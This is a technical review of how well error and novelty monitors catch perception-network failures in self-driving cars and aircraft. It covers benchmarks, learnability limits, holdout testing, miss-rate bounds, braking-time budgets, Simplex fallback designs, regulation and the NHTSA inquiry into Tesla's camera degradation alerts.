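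The feature monitor had the opposite problem. Under the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images, but the monitor's safety gain was only 0.047. Only 36% of the outputs it rejected were wrong, so an output was less likely to be wrong if the monitor rejected it.

Dario and colleagues attribute this to the monitor's dependence on the detector, since a disturbance that affects one also affects the other. A more specific reason may be that the monitor examines only detected boxes. If noise makes the detector miss the runway, there is no box to examine and the monitor accepts the image. A correct output always includes a box, and noise may have changed that box's features enough to raise an alarm. This would explain why the alarms fell mostly on correct outputs, but it is an inference, because the published results don't separate missed runways from misplaced boxes.

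The input monitor also did not handle every corruption as well as it handled noise. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, from 20.2% to 38.6%, yet the monitor rejected 19.4% of these images, barely more than the 19.1% it rejected without corruption. Apparently this blur hardly changed the four properties the monitor measures. In heavy fog, by contrast, the monitor rejected 95% of images, although the detector was still right on 71%.

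Even together, the two monitors caught 29% of the errors on images with medium-severity frosted blur, while rejecting 33% of the images. Rejecting a third of the images at random would have caught slightly more errors.

### Near and far novelty

Image classifiers have much larger benchmarks, though most test novelty detection rather than error detection. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares nearly 40 methods for detecting objects from unknown classes. It separates near novelty, which is hard to distinguish from the known classes, from far novelty, which is easier. For ImageNet, the near group consists of photographs from other object classes, and the far group includes textures and wildlife photographs.

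The table gives the AUROC of six scores on the same standard network, ResNet-50. ASH reshapes the network's late features before computing a score.

| Score | Near novelty | Far novelty |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| k-nearest neighbour | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ASH beats the simple MSP score by more than ten points on far novelty but by only two on near novelty. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers mostly designed their methods for far novelty and tested them on it. The best result on near novelty, 82.2%, came from combining ASH with AugMix, a training method that mixes altered versions of each training image.

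No method performed best on every benchmark. ReAct and ASH did well on ImageNet with ResNet-50, but were less competitive on small images and much worse with vision transformers. A monitor chosen for its score on objects very unlike the known ones may also help little when an unknown object resembles a known one, such as an unusual vehicle that looks like a van.

### Shifts that leave the label unchanged

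Zhang and colleagues also tested whether detectors raise false alarms when familiar objects look different. They added corrupted photographs, drawings and other artistic versions, and newly collected photographs of the known classes, and counted all of them as familiar. For most detectors, AUROC on near novelty fell by more than ten points; MSP's fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which arranges the classes in groups, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best result was 69.7%, again with AugMix training but a different detection score.

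Including the altered images lowered the network's accuracy on the familiar images from 76% to 54%, although researchers often treat such shifts as harmless because a blurred dog is still a dog. The network misclassified nearly half of the images that a detector is supposed to accept under this benchmark, so an error monitor that correctly rejected them would lose points. A developer who uses this benchmark should therefore score correctly classified and misclassified images separately.

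A later benchmark in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) instead rewards detectors for flagging covariate shifts, because such shifts can make a network unreliable. Adversarial images and images from generative models were among the hardest inputs for detectors that work with an already trained network.

### Whether foundation models close the gap

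Foundation models learn from far more varied images than ordinary classifiers, so their features might separate objects that a classifier confuses. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this. DINOv2, with only a simple classifier trained on its features, outperformed a conventionally trained network of the same design in every comparison. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, was clearly better on far novelty but not on near novelty.

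In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), foundation models again beat networks trained only on ImageNet by a large margin. On one set of closely related classes, DINOv2 with a k-nearest-neighbour score missed 17.2% of unfamiliar images, compared with 29.9% for CLIP. But DINOv2 did poorly on some categories, possibly because they were rare in its training data. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that CLIP gets significantly worse under covariate shift, and suggests that adapting CLIP to the known classes can make it overconfident about unknown ones.

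In September 2026, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues published a harder test, *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, using unknown objects found in ImageNet's own validation set. They started with 2,597 images that a recent relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators judged each image separately, and a third joined them when they disagreed. The annotators found a known class in 962 images and could not settle on a label for another 980. The remaining 655 showed objects from 522 other classes, such as a fish, the Denison barb, that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. Because people had already mistaken these objects for a known class, the images are selected for unknown objects that closely resemble known classes.

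The next table shows how often detectors applied to EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier in the study, missed unfamiliar images when they flagged 5% of familiar ones. Each row reports the best of 21 detectors for that image set, so a developer who can't use the test images to choose a detector should expect more misses.

| Unfamiliar images | Missed |
|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 1.2% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
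| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

Larger models helped only a little on the new set. ResNet-50 missed 80.2% of the images, and DINOv3, a foundation model with 6.7 billion parameters, still missed 64.4%. Models like CLIP that compare images with text missed between 71.8% and 87.0% when they used only the names of the known classes.

These text-based models improved when they also received negative labels, which are names of things outside the known classes. The model converts the image and each name into vectors and computes their cosine similarity. With sums over the known names and the negative ones, the score is

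s = Σ_known e^(100 cos) / (Σ_known e^(100 cos) + Σ_negative e^(100 cos))

A low s marks the image as unfamiliar. Suppose a photo of the barb has a similarity of 0.30 to "electric ray" and 0.32 to "Denison barb", and all other names are too dissimilar to matter. Then s is e³⁰ / (e³⁰ + e³²), or 12%, and the monitor raises an alarm. If "Denison barb" were not on the list, s would be close to 100% and the monitor would accept the image.

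The choice of names made a large difference for SigLIP2, the best of the text-based models.

| Negative labels | Missed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words unlike the known classes | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the known classes, listed by a language model | 51.3% |
| The 522 correct names | 6.0% |

SigLIP2 separated nearly all of the images when given the correct names, so its features contain the necessary information. Without those names, even the best list left about half of the unknown objects undetected. A developer can improve the list, but it will still omit objects that nobody foresaw.

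The 65% comes from these 655 images, which were selected for being confusing and make up only 1.3% of the validation set, so it doesn't describe novel objects in general. The test also can't show how foundation models handle objects that are new to them, because their huge training sets may have included Denison barbs. On current evidence, their features make novel objects easy to detect when they are very different from the known classes, and much easier to detect when they are moderately similar, but don't do the same for those that most resemble a known class. Better features also don't guarantee that a monitor will work when conditions change, as shown by the results for missed people with KGFP, which uses DINO.

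### When novelty detection can be learned

Better methods may reduce these misses, but any method that learns only from familiar data is limited in what it can guarantee. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) worked out several conditions under which such a guarantee exists.

Let α be the share of inputs that are novel. Leaving aside mistakes among the known classes, the risk of a monitor h is

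R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

where R_in is the share of familiar inputs it rejects and R_out the share of novel inputs it accepts. Novelty detection is learnable for a set of situations if one training method gets ever closer to the lowest possible risk in each of them as the number of familiar examples grows. A situation here means a distribution of familiar inputs, a distribution of novel inputs and a value of α.

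The first obstacle is that familiar and novel inputs can overlap. Suppose a fifth of familiar inputs are indistinguishable from a fifth of novel ones, and the monitor gets everything else right. If α is the fraction of inputs that are novel, accepting the ambiguous inputs gives a risk of 0.2α, and rejecting them gives a risk of 0.2(1 − α). When 1% of inputs are novel, these risks are 0.2% and 19.8%. When 90% are novel, they are 18% and 2%. The familiar training data contain no information about α, so no training method can make the right choice in both situations.

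Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and novel inputs do not overlap, because a limited sample leaves gaps and does not show which kind of input a gap contains. For common detectors built on neural networks, including those based on softmax and energy, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that is little practical help because even at 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels per colour, there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images.

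Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar limits for AUROC in an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. Choosing a threshold is therefore not the only difficulty, since even a good ranking cannot be guaranteed.

The results are more favourable when novel inputs always lie at least a distance τ from familiar ones. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) describe a general procedure that accepts only inputs that cannot be novel under the stated assumptions. When τ is known, the procedure accepts any input within τ of a training example. It never accepts a novel input, and false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region. This rule is the k-nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of τ.

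Garov and Chaudhuri also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They showed that the absence of overlap does not make detection learnable, even when the number of examples needed can differ from one situation to the next. The table lists their main results.

| Assumption | Learnable if the number of examples may vary | Learnable with one number for all situations |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
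| A gap of more than τ | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and one of the two distributions has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (without dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| As above, and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes | No |

These theorems show that no training method using only familiar data can be guaranteed to do nearly as well as possible against every conceivable novelty. Good detection of particular kinds of novelty is still possible, as the results on far novelty show. The theorems don't apply to monitors that have other information, such as lidar measurements or a list of negative labels. Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different algorithms.

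These assumptions are a problem for developers because they concern inputs nobody has seen. The gap must also exist in the space where the monitor measures distance. A dog and a cat look different, but the network by Li and colleagues gave them nearly the same features, so there was no gap for a distance score on those features to detect.

### Holding out whole causes

Since no guarantee covers every kind of error, a developer can only collect evidence about how well the monitor copes with new ones. The best available substitute for an unforeseen error is a known one that the developer has kept away from the monitor:

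1. Group the known errors by cause, such as fog, glare, unknown objects or a faulty sensor.
2. Leave out one whole cause while building the monitor, choosing its threshold and calibrating it.
3. Freeze the monitor, then measure its miss rate and false alarm rate on the cause left out.
4. Repeat this for every cause, and report the worst result as well as the average.
5. Check whether the monitor gets worse in the same conditions as the network.

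A random split puts examples of every cause of error in both the training and test sets, so it does not test for errors that are hard to predict. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recall a network that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise watermarks from particular hospitals. Test images from the same hospitals have the same watermarks, so only images from other hospitals can expose the fault.

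The causes left out must also differ enough from those that remain. Zhang and colleagues require separate classes of unfamiliar images for training, tuning and testing. In the first version of their benchmark, some training and test classes overlapped, which turned novelty detection into ordinary classification. Even with separate classes, similarity between training and test images can raise a method's score. One method trained with extra unfamiliar images had the highest AUROC on near novelty for CIFAR-100, where one of the test sets resembled those images. On far novelty, several methods trained without such images did better. A developer who leaves out frosted blur should therefore leave out defocus blur as well.

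If possible, the network's training data should also exclude the cause of the errors, such as fog. Otherwise the test shows how the monitor handles fog after the network has learned to deal with it, when the network may make fewer and different errors. Retraining the network for every cause is expensive, so a developer might do this only for the few causes that matter most.

The threshold has to stay fixed because moving it can change the result completely, as it did in the tests by Dang and colleagues. A developer who adjusts the threshold after seeing the foggy images is no longer testing an unforeseen condition. The report should also include the false alarm rate, because without it the runway input monitor would appear perfect under noise.

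An average can hide a condition in which the monitor misses most errors. Across all fifteen conditions in the runway test, the input monitor caught 82% of the detector's errors, but under medium frosted blur it caught only 16%. The 82% average also applies only if all conditions are equally common. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues object to ordinary test sets partly because those sets fix how often each shift occurs, which can change during operation. With separate results for each condition, an operator can recalculate the average when the weather or the cameras change.

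A developer can look for shared failures by comparing the network's error rate with the monitor's miss rate in each condition. On clean images, the feature monitor caught 20% of the runway detector's errors. As Gaussian noise increased from mild to heavy, the detector's error rate rose from 32% to 60% and then 82%, while the share of errors the monitor caught fell from 12% to 6%. If the monitor had still caught 20% under the heaviest noise, the residual hazard would have been 0.65 instead of 0.77.

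Another check is to take images in which the network missed a pedestrian, paint out the pedestrian and run the monitor again. If the score hardly changes, it probably doesn't depend on the pedestrian, and any alarm comes from something else in the scene. The editing has to be careful, because visible traces of it could raise the score.

### What a test without misses proves

Suppose the monitor catches every error in the test. If its true miss rate is p and the n errors are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance falls to 5%:

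(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Showing that the miss rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 errors with no misses. If the monitor misses one, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs about 470 errors. To show the same for each of fifteen conditions, with 95% confidence in all fifteen claims together, the developer would need about 570 errors per condition, with no misses in any of them.

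The n in this formula counts separate errors, not frames. The corrupted runway test has 33,180 images, but they show only 79 runways. Even if there were one independent error per runway and a monitor caught them all, the bound would be almost 4%.

Independent errors are slow to collect. If a network makes one every 100 kilometres, collecting 300 takes 30,000 kilometres of driving, along with labels good enough to reveal each error. An improved network makes fewer errors, so testing its monitor takes even longer.

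The bound covers only the kinds of error in the sample, because the calculation assumes that future errors come from the same distribution. Suppose the monitor misses 1% of errors of the tested kinds. If 10% of the errors in operation have a new cause and the monitor misses all of these, its overall miss rate is about 11%, and testing it on more errors of the old kinds would not reveal this.

A developer can estimate what share of future errors will have causes that never appeared in the test. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the number of causes that appear exactly once by the total number of errors. If 12 of 300 errors have a cause that appears only once, about 4% of future errors will have a new cause. The estimate depends on how finely the developer groups the causes, and it fails if operating conditions change, such as when the system moves to a new city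 or receives a new camera.

Holding out whole causes gives more relevant evidence, but the sample size is then the number of causes. Suppose a monitor coped well with all five kinds of corruption in the runway test, each held out in turn. Even if those five were a random sample of all possible causes, the monitor could still fail on up to 45% of other causes at the same level of confidence (0.55⁵ is about 0.05). The sample is not random, because researchers chose the five from corruptions they already knew how to simulate. An attacker's inputs aren't random either, so the bound doesn't apply to someone who is looking for errors the monitor misses.

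## Acting on the monitor and making the case for its use

Even an alarm that catches an unforeseen error helps only if enough time remains to act on it. Time passes while the monitor detects the error, the system chooses a response, and the vehicle reaches a safe state. A developer who wants to rely on the monitor has to show that these delays fit into the time available.

### How much delay a car can afford

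Let D be the distance at which a hazard first becomes detectable, v the car's speed and a its deceleration under braking. The car needs v²/(2a) to stop, so the time available for everything before full braking is

t = D/v − v/(2a)

Suppose a pedestrian becomes detectable at 80 metres, and the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s² on a dry road and 3 m/s² on a wet one.

| Speed | Braking distance, dry | Affordable delay, dry | Braking distance, wet | Affordable delay, wet |
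|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 mph (10 m/s) | 10 m | 7.0 s | 17 m | 6.3 s |
| 45 mph (20 m/s) | 40 m | 2.0 s | 67 m | 0.7 s |
| 56 mph (25 m/s) | 63 m | 0.7 s | 104 m | none |
| 67 mph (30 m/s) | 90 m | none | 150 m | none |

Now suppose the network and monitor need 0.1 seconds per image, waiting for three alarms in a row adds 0.2, the planner takes 0.1, and the brakes take 0.2 to reach full force. With this total delay of 0.6 seconds, the car can still stop in time from 45 mph on a wet road, but with only about a metre to spare. Handing control to the driver would take too long even on a dry road, because drivers in the experiment with the heartbeat display needed more than two seconds just to react.

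Braking slightly too late does a lot of damage. At 45 mph on the dry road, a car that starts braking 0.1 seconds too late hits the pedestrian at 10 mph, and one that starts 0.5 seconds too late hits at 22 mph. The impact speeds are this high because a braking car covers most of its stopping distance while still going fast.

A car that slows early from 56 to 45 mph on the dry road can tolerate a delay of 2.0 seconds instead of 0.7. A graded uncertainty is useful here because a moderate value can justify a mild response that leaves more time for a later alarm.

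Aher proposes a scheme of this kind for the camera health index. Above 0.9, the car drives normally. Between 0.6 and 0.9, it might keep more distance or check its detections against another sensor. Below 0.6, it alerts the driver, requests a handover or carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre. Two images with the same index may need different responses, because moderate fog affects the whole view while a blocked lens may hide one pedestrian.

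Aher measured in units of severity how early the index gives a warning, and these don't translate directly into seconds. For fog, the warning came 0.5 units before the detector lost a fifth of its accuracy. That gives five minutes' notice if fog thickens from nothing to full severity over ten minutes, but only one second if the car drives into a fog bank within two seconds. Motion blur left only 0.1 units, and mud that hits the lens all at once would leave no time.

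### When stopping is dangerous or impossible

Braking hard can cause a rear-end collision. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the second hits the first whenever its driver's reaction time is longer than the gap between the cars in seconds. A driver who follows one second behind and takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit a car that makes an emergency stop. Braking at 2 m/s² gives that driver a chance to respond, but stopping from 67 mph then takes 15 seconds and 225 metres.

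The right fallback on a motorway depends on what triggered the alarm. A likely obstacle ahead may justify hard braking, while a gradual loss of visibility calls for slowing gently and leaving the carriageway. But the car needs perception to change lanes and find the hard shoulder, and the alarm means that its perception may be unreliable. It therefore needs a second sensor or a stored map for this manoeuvre, or it has to begin while the cameras still work.

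A car that stops in its lane also becomes an obstacle to other traffic. *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* (Lambert, 2026) reports a fatal crash in Florida after a Model 3 had stopped in a live lane of Interstate 4. According to Tesla's data, driver assistance was engaged, but state troopers could not say why the car had stopped. The crash is therefore evidence that stopping in fast traffic is dangerous, but it does not show that a fallback failed.

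An aircraft on approach cannot stop. At 70 metres a second on a three-degree slope, it is about 16 seconds from touchdown when it is 60 metres above the runway. It can switch to another source of position data, such as satellite navigation or the pilot's own view, or break off the approach and climb away.

An aircraft using Valentin and colleagues' landing system, which checks the runway corners against each other, could discard one rejected set of corners and continue briefly on its last known position and speed. If it broke off the approach only after half a second of continuous rejections, it would descend less than two metres while waiting. A stricter rule would be hard to use in practice if the monitor rejected as many images as the three runway monitors of Dario and colleagues, which together rejected four in ten.

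### A simple component that can take over

A developer can use runtime assurance, which gives the vehicle a second component simple enough to verify, instead of estimating whether the network is wrong. In Sha's Simplex architecture for control systems, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple, verified one takes over when the system approaches an unsafe state.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier version for cars called Perception Simplex. Its safety layer finds obstacles by grouping lidar points with a classical algorithm that involves no learning. The geometry of the sensor guarantees that this algorithm detects an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

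y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. With illustrative values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, the guarantee covers a half-metre obstacle only from 30 metres. A car with the 0.6-second delay from the earlier example would have to stay below about 33 mph on a dry road to be sure of stopping for it.

If the driving network misses an obstacle that the safety layer classifies as critical, the safety layer brakes the car to a full stop. It doesn't need an error score, so it works just as well when the network is confident. That makes it one of the few defences against silent failures whose cause nobody foresaw. However, it checks only whether something is there, not what it is, and its guarantee holds only if the obstacle is stationary and the sensors are working. It also stops the car for harmless objects beside the lane, because it has no information about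 lanes.

Synergistic Simplex reduces these needless stops by letting the two layers exchange information. The safety layer can send the planner the location of an obstacle the planner missed and request a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the safety check and brakes otherwise. The safety layer may also use the network's lane detection. It then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything farther away.

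Designers normally keep unverified outputs out of a safety layer. Bansal and colleagues prove that using lane detection there preserves the original guarantee against missed obstacles, as long as lane detection is correct, does not feed into obstacle detection, and does not depend on it. The safety layer must not use anything that obstacle detection relies on, because a single fault could then cause errors in both the detector and the check on it.

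They tested the use of lane information in a driving simulator by making the network miss a parked obstacle. Each system made ten runs with the obstacle in the lane and ten with it just beside the lane.

| System | Obstacle in lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside lane: runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 | 7 |

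The driving network in this simulator could not accept constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested replanning separately in another simulator. There, the car got past the obstacle in its lane instead of stopping in 29 of 39 runs. They have not yet shown the monitor and replanning working together in one system. The main tests took place in clear daylight without traffic. The lidar scanned only twice a second, so a car at 45 mph would travel ten metres between scans.

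A larger concern is what happens when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to an unsafe action, f₂ the same for an obstacle fault, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. If both faults are present, the probability of an unsafe action is

- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with Synergistic Simplex
- f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) without a safety layer

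With f₁ = 0.3, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, these come to 30%, 62% and 93%. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal and point out that neither design guarantees safety in this case. But in their system, one network produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. The proof requires only that neither output feeds into the other, so low sun or fog could still spoil both at once.

### Correcting the perceived state

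A gentler approach keeps the original controller in charge but gives it a more cautious description of the scene. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tried this on a simulated car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. The correction has two steps:

1. A second network, trained on pairs of perceived and true states, takes the perceived state and produces a set of true states that could lie behind it.
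2. The system picks the riskiest state in that set and passes it to the controller.

If the perception network estimates that the vehicle ahead is 30 metres away, and the true distance could be anywhere from 24 to 33, the controller acts as if it were 24. The controller uses graded uncertainty directly, so a wider set of possible distances makes the car more cautious without any alarm. Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe if the set always contains the true state and the controller would be safe with perfect perception.

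The 54 test scenarios combined three tracks, six weather conditions and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real perception networks, it left its lane or hit the other vehicle in 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the car took on average only 2.8% longer to finish them than with perfect perception.

In the other 12, the true state lay outside the set at some point. This also happened for about 9% of the data that Miao and colleagues had held back from training, although a brief lapse often does not cause a failure. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one steering controller and none with another, so a controller that tolerates more error can make up for some of the errors that the correction misses.

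The two designs suit different errors. Correction keeps the car moving and needs no separate obstacle detector, but it learns the size of the perception errors from examples, so it is weakest when an error has a new cause. It is also of little use if the network overlooks the vehicle ahead, because there is no reported distance to correct. The lidar check in Perception Simplex is designed to catch such missed obstacles, but it responds by stopping the car.

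### What regulators ask for

Aviation has traditionally been stricter. The target for transport aircraft is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, as Valentin and colleagues note in their 2026 study of a runway network. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence from operation alone would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. The world's 40 million commercial flights a year, at two hours each, would need almost four decades to accumulate that many. DO-178C, the standard for software in commercial aircraft, therefore treats testing as only one part of verification.

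The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. According to Valentin and colleagues, the guidance identifies three things to monitor during operation: the network's input, its output, and its internal representation of the situation. This list does not specify whether a monitor should produce an alarm or a grade. Valentin and colleagues offer a graded check for runway features and an accept-or-reject check on the runway corners as steps towards meeting the guidance.

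ISO 21448 covers road-vehicle hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera network misses a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in vehicles.

The developer needs a safety case for either kind of output, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. For an alarm, the safety case should state which errors count, how many the monitor misses under each condition, how long the monitor takes to raise the alarm, and the highest speed at which the fallback still works. A graded uncertainty also needs evidence that it is well calibrated around every value at which the planner changes its response. A Simplex design shifts much of the argument from the network to the simple component and its assumptions, which engineers can examine one by one.

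### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving concerns the same sequence of detection, warning and response in cars already on the road. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the regulator NHTSA, describes crashes in which the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The conditions included sun glare and airborne obscurants, a category that covers fog and dust. A very late alert hardly helps the driver, because at 45 mph one second's warning leaves 20 metres, half of what the car in the earlier example needs to stop on a dry road.

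Tesla introduced the degradation monitor in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. Radar could have served as a separate check. Tesla began developing an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated version, and in March 2026 it did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

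According to NHTSA, Tesla has also said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. If so, the technique would prevent some errors instead of detecting them, and the monitor would still have to detect errors caused by fog and dust.

In its letter of 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obscured area once it comes into view, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how long after the alert it disengages. It also asks how far away the cameras can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and which conditions the monitor cannot recognise. With these answers and the car's braking performance, an engineer could work out the speed at which a warning comes too late.

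The alert's appearance and sound also matter, because a driver could miss a less noticeable alert even if the monitor detects the problem on time. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek's coverage, NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. The report gives 12 August as Tesla's deadline to respond, with fines of up to $27,874 a day after that.

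An engineering analysis typically precedes a recall, as Electrek explains, but it can also end without one. The investigation was still open in July 2026.

### Keeping the monitor reliable

A monitor that worked when it was approved can get worse in service, and its misses are hard to find because they raise no alarm. The developer can search the logs for signs of them, such as a pedestrian who first appears at close range, a driver who brakes suddenly, or lidar points where the camera network reported an empty road. These searches are more likely to find errors that had consequences or that another sensor picked up.

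To estimate the miss rate without this bias, people also have to label a random sample of accepted outputs. In the earlier example of 10,000 frames, 10 of the 9,415 accepted frames were wrong, so people would have to label about 28,000 accepted frames to find 30 misses. Poor records can hide a problem across a whole fleet. NHTSA found that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with the system engaged, and that some crashes may have gone unreported as a result.

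The threshold must be rechecked after every change to the network, and an archive of past errors becomes less useful for this as the network improves. Suppose a conformal threshold is based on 99 past errors, and the new version corrects 60 of them. The remaining 39 support a miss-rate bound of 2.5% at best, instead of 1%. They are also the old network's hardest cases, which may differ from the mistakes the new version has begun to make. The 1% bound does not apply to the new version until the developer has collected enough new errors.

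A new camera, or the same one in a different position, can shift the scores even if the network stays the same. Aher warns that the limits for the camera health index need recalibrating for each vehicle, camera position and set of operating conditions. Aher also does not simulate dead pixels, a misaligned lens or the slow ageing of the sensor. Ageing is especially hard to detect with a monitor that keeps updating its baseline from recent images. If the picture becomes slightly hazier every week, such a monitor may adapt each time and never raise an alarm. Using fixed reference measurements from when the camera was new avoids this.

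An operator may not be able to tell from the alarm rate that a monitor is failing, because most alarms are false. If the monitor in the 10,000-frame example caught half as many errors and nothing else changed, the number of alarms would fall only from 585 to 540. A week of good weather could cause the same drop.

Replaying known errors is a much more sensitive test. A monitor that used to flag 90 of 100 stored errors and now flags 45 has deteriorated. A car could run a small version of this test each time it starts, and limit its speed or disable self-driving if the monitor fails. Stored images bypass the camera, however, so the car has to test the camera separately, for example by checking how sharp a fixed part of the bodywork looks in its images.
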